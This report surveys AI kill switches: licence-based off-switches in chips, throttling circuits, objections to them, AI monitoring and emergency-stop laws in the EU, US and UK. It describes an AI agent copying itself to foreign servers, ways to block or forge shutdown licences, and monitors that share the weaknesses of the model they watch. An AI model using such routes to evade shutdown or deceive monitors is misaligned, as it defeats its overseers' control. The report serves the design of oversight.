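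Most incidents would call for something between the simplest and the most drastic ways of shutting a system off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by level, from the physical infrastructure up to the software and networks through which a model acts. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. For example, a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site, and a network operator can block one address or many. Each level has an owner who can carry out the order, and that owner may not be the company that developed the model.

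If a criminal uses a company's model to write malicious software, the company can block the account within seconds without disrupting its other customers. Shutdown is harder if an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, has copied itself to rented servers abroad. Its developer may not know about the copy, and the server firm can switch the servers off but has no reason to suspect the customer. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown would have to find out where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive remedy is, who controls it and how to check that it worked. A plant's shutdown system avoids most of these questions because engineers connect a particular sensor to a particular valve in advance.

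### An off-switch in every chip

An off-switch inside an AI chip would work without anyone having to find the building that houses the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block does a minor but essential job, such as performing some of the chip's additions or routing some of its data, and stops unless it has recent permission.

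1. When the chip is turned on, the block's allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number so long that it will practically never repeat. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result, called a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
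5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each licence is valid for only one random number. Nobody can steal the secret key from the chip either, because the chip contains only the public key. The chip stops when it receives no signal, just as a signalling relay drops when its current stops. The design has no "off" message, because a message might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room.

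Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many blocks is a defence against attackers with physical access to the chip. They might disturb its voltage, as in the Plundervolt attack, or edit its circuits with an ion beam, but they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip.

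Ten thousand blocks give much less protection against failures that share a cause. A stolen signing key would unlock every block that relies on it, and a design error would appear in every copy. Petrie therefore suggests different keys for different batches of chips, and a mixture of block designs on each chip.

One of these designs uses no cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break it. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 that the block has picked at random. Petrie assumes that after five years the licences have revealed half the secret. A forger would then know about 25 of the 50 bits. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations of the rest would take about a year at one per second.

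That estimate looks generous. If the forger can ask for a new selection after each wrong guess, each bit has a three in four chance of being right, because the forger knows half the bits and will guess about half of the rest correctly. All 50 would be right about once in 1.8 million attempts, which would take about six weeks at two seconds an attempt. The forger would still have to repeat this for most of the blocks on the chip.

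Choosing the length of a licence means trading missed stops against needless ones. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop a legitimate data centre. But a chip could then run for days after the authoriser had decided to stop it, which might be soon enough for a stolen chip but far too late for an attack that takes an hour. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that a chip should need a message every minute to keep running. This would stop a chip quickly, but any network failure of more than a minute would stop it too.

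The design exists only on paper. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones. The random numbers come to only about 10 kilobytes, but owners of data centres with no outside connection may object to letting any data out. Outsiders would also have to trust the factory, so Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

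### Slowing a chip down

A complete shutdown is a drastic response when nobody is sure anything is wrong. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that slow an AI chip by degrees. They argue that this would give people time to investigate while other programs on the chip kept running.

AI chips can calculate faster than their main memory can supply data, so they keep the data they use most in a cache, a smaller and faster memory on the chip. Most of the proposed circuits restrict the cache. One of them works like this:

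1. A trigger selects a level between the full cache and one-eighth of it.
2. Within one clock cycle, the circuit closes part of the cache to new data. Data already there stays usable for a while.
3. As the program moves on to other data, less of what it needs fits in the cache.
4. The program has to fetch more from main memory, and the parts of the chip that do the calculations spend more time waiting.

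Language models first read the whole prompt at once and then write the answer piece by piece. Ma and Forzani found that different restrictions slow these two phases. The table gives the loss of speed at each restriction's strongest setting and the number of flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) the restriction would add to a chip.

| What the circuit restricts | Speed lost reading the prompt | Speed lost writing the answer | Flip-flops added |
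|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay before the cache responds | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate at which the cache sends data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to read a long document and 80 seconds to write a report on it. Shrinking the cache would lengthen the job from 100 seconds to about 180. Delaying the cache's responses would lengthen it to about 420, because the delay slows writing, the longer phase. Shrinking the cache would have the greater effect on an AI system that mostly read, so a chip would need at least two of these circuits.

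These figures come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, and nobody has built the circuits into a real chip. In the simulation, restricting access to the cores' memory took full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's normal speed. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models. The three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI, though limiting the cores' memory did slow one scientific simulation. Turning off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything.

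Slowing an AI system does not necessarily make it safe. At an 80% loss of speed, a ten-minute attack takes fifty minutes, which helps only if someone uses the extra forty minutes to respond. A system that could spread to five slowed chips might also do as much work as it had done on one chip at full speed.

Ma and Forzani assume that no software can reach the circuits and that no attacker can alter the chip. The first assumption is hard to meet, as the MacBook's camera light showed, because something has to tell the circuits when to act. If the order comes from outside the chip, an attacker can block it and keep the chip running at full speed. A chip with Petrie's blocks, by contrast, eventually stops if it receives nothing.

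### The objection to switches in chips

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement against building kill switches or backdoors into chips. Congress was considering a bill on tracking exported AI chips, and Chinese officials had just summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and owners could not control. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security weaknesses. He considered a phone's remote-wipe function different because it is optional software that the user controls.

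The objection was partly aimed at a power that the bill did not contain. The bill mainly required a way to verify a chip's location, which can be done without a way to disable the chip. The objection applies more directly to designs like Petrie's. Those chips don't accept orders to stop, so an intruder couldn't send a false one, but could block their licences or attack the authoriser. Destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, which makes this less likely but gives thieves more places to steal the key from.

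The other main objection concerns governments. The Center for Data Innovation wrote *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) in response to two think-tank proposals for controls in chips. It warned that these controls would raise costs, make American chips less competitive and leave foreign customers afraid that Washington could shut down their computers. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same thing.

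To guard against the theft of a key, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, which also bears on this fear. How well that works depends on how many must approve. If any three of five authorities can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys, and the chips stop only when three authorities refuse. Requiring all five means a thief needs five keys, but it also lets any one government stop every chip by withholding its approval. Plant engineers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must agree before a shutdown. A customer who objects to needing permission at all would still object under any voting rule.

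### Deciding when to act

Factory interlocks respond to a simple condition, such as an open door, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI system has begun to do harm. Ma and Forzani leave detection to others, and mention two options: a signed order from a trusted authority, or circuits on the chip that would classify the model's behaviour.

A second AI model can monitor the first, reading its output far faster than a person can. However, the York researchers who distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic controls, and who also rank controls for AI, warn about using one model to guard another of the same kind. The two may have learned from much the same data and have the same weaknesses, so a prompt that misleads one may mislead both. Knight and Leveson found this problem in separately written programs, and two copies of one model have even more in common. A monitor that checks a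 physical limit, such as a drone's distance from a boundary, can work without analysing the model.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control. It advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, and that operators should be able to keep control of the process without the AI. A plant that follows this advice can treat the AI like any other part of its ordinary control system, with the shutdown system and relief valves still in place if it fails.

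An AI system that acts only through computers has no relief valve, so people often have to decide whether to switch it off. Nitzberg told Hall that they might have to act before they had all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thought a kill switch would be hopeless at a company that hadn't settled its policies in advance. Vermeer saw a problem even where the switch is trivial to build, because a shutdown costs a company money and may help its competitors. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

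### Laws and bills

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest equivalent to an emergency-stop rule for AI. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can, where appropriate, halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The wording resembles the rules for machinery, but the button can be software inside the system it stops. The article was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

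The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) is a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year by offering such models to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

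After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The definition includes unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes a model interfering with a lawful shutdown order or concealing what it is doing from a monitor, even if nobody has been hurt. A company could appeal an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The bill calls for regulators to consider gentler steps, including slowing the model or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version, which matters for hospitals and other services that can't safely stop.

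The bill doesn't specify hardware, so a company could comply with software on its own servers, which would give it no control over copies that others had downloaded or stolen. The fines may also be too small for the largest companies. They reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Either maximum would exceed the income of a company at the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. But a company that earned $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than shutting down, though the government could also go to court. According to Hall, the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

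On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count the order among recent moves towards requiring a kill switch.

The British proposal is the most physical, because it covers data centres as well as models. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and the sponsors included Conservatives. The House of Commons finished with the bill on 16 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025), and two members of the House of Lords then proposed a revised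 version.

The Lords version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), calls for regulations requiring data centres and AI providers to install whatever "technical infrastructure" they need to obey a shutdown order. It doesn't specify whether this means a circuit breaker or a program. Data centres and providers would also need a secure channel for receiving orders and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. The American bill doesn't require exercises, although an untested switch can fail unnoticed, as the breakers at Salem did. After a shutdown order, a data centre or provider would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming operations.

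| | What someone must be able to stop | Does it specify hardware? | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Law, with a delay proposed in November 2025 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial models | No | $20 million a day | In committee in mid-September 2026 |
| UK amendment, Lords version | Data centres and widely used AI systems | Only unspecified "technical infrastructure" | Two years in prison | Proposed in August 2026, without government support |

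Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the headline suggests one reason, that a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a fair point about models running abroad, but it is weaker against the amendment's other purpose, to stop an AI system in a British data centre from damaging British services.

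Ministers have looked at other powers instead. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and says detailed rules will follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine such broad powers, and that the makers of the American and Chinese models Britain depends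 on might delay releasing them there.
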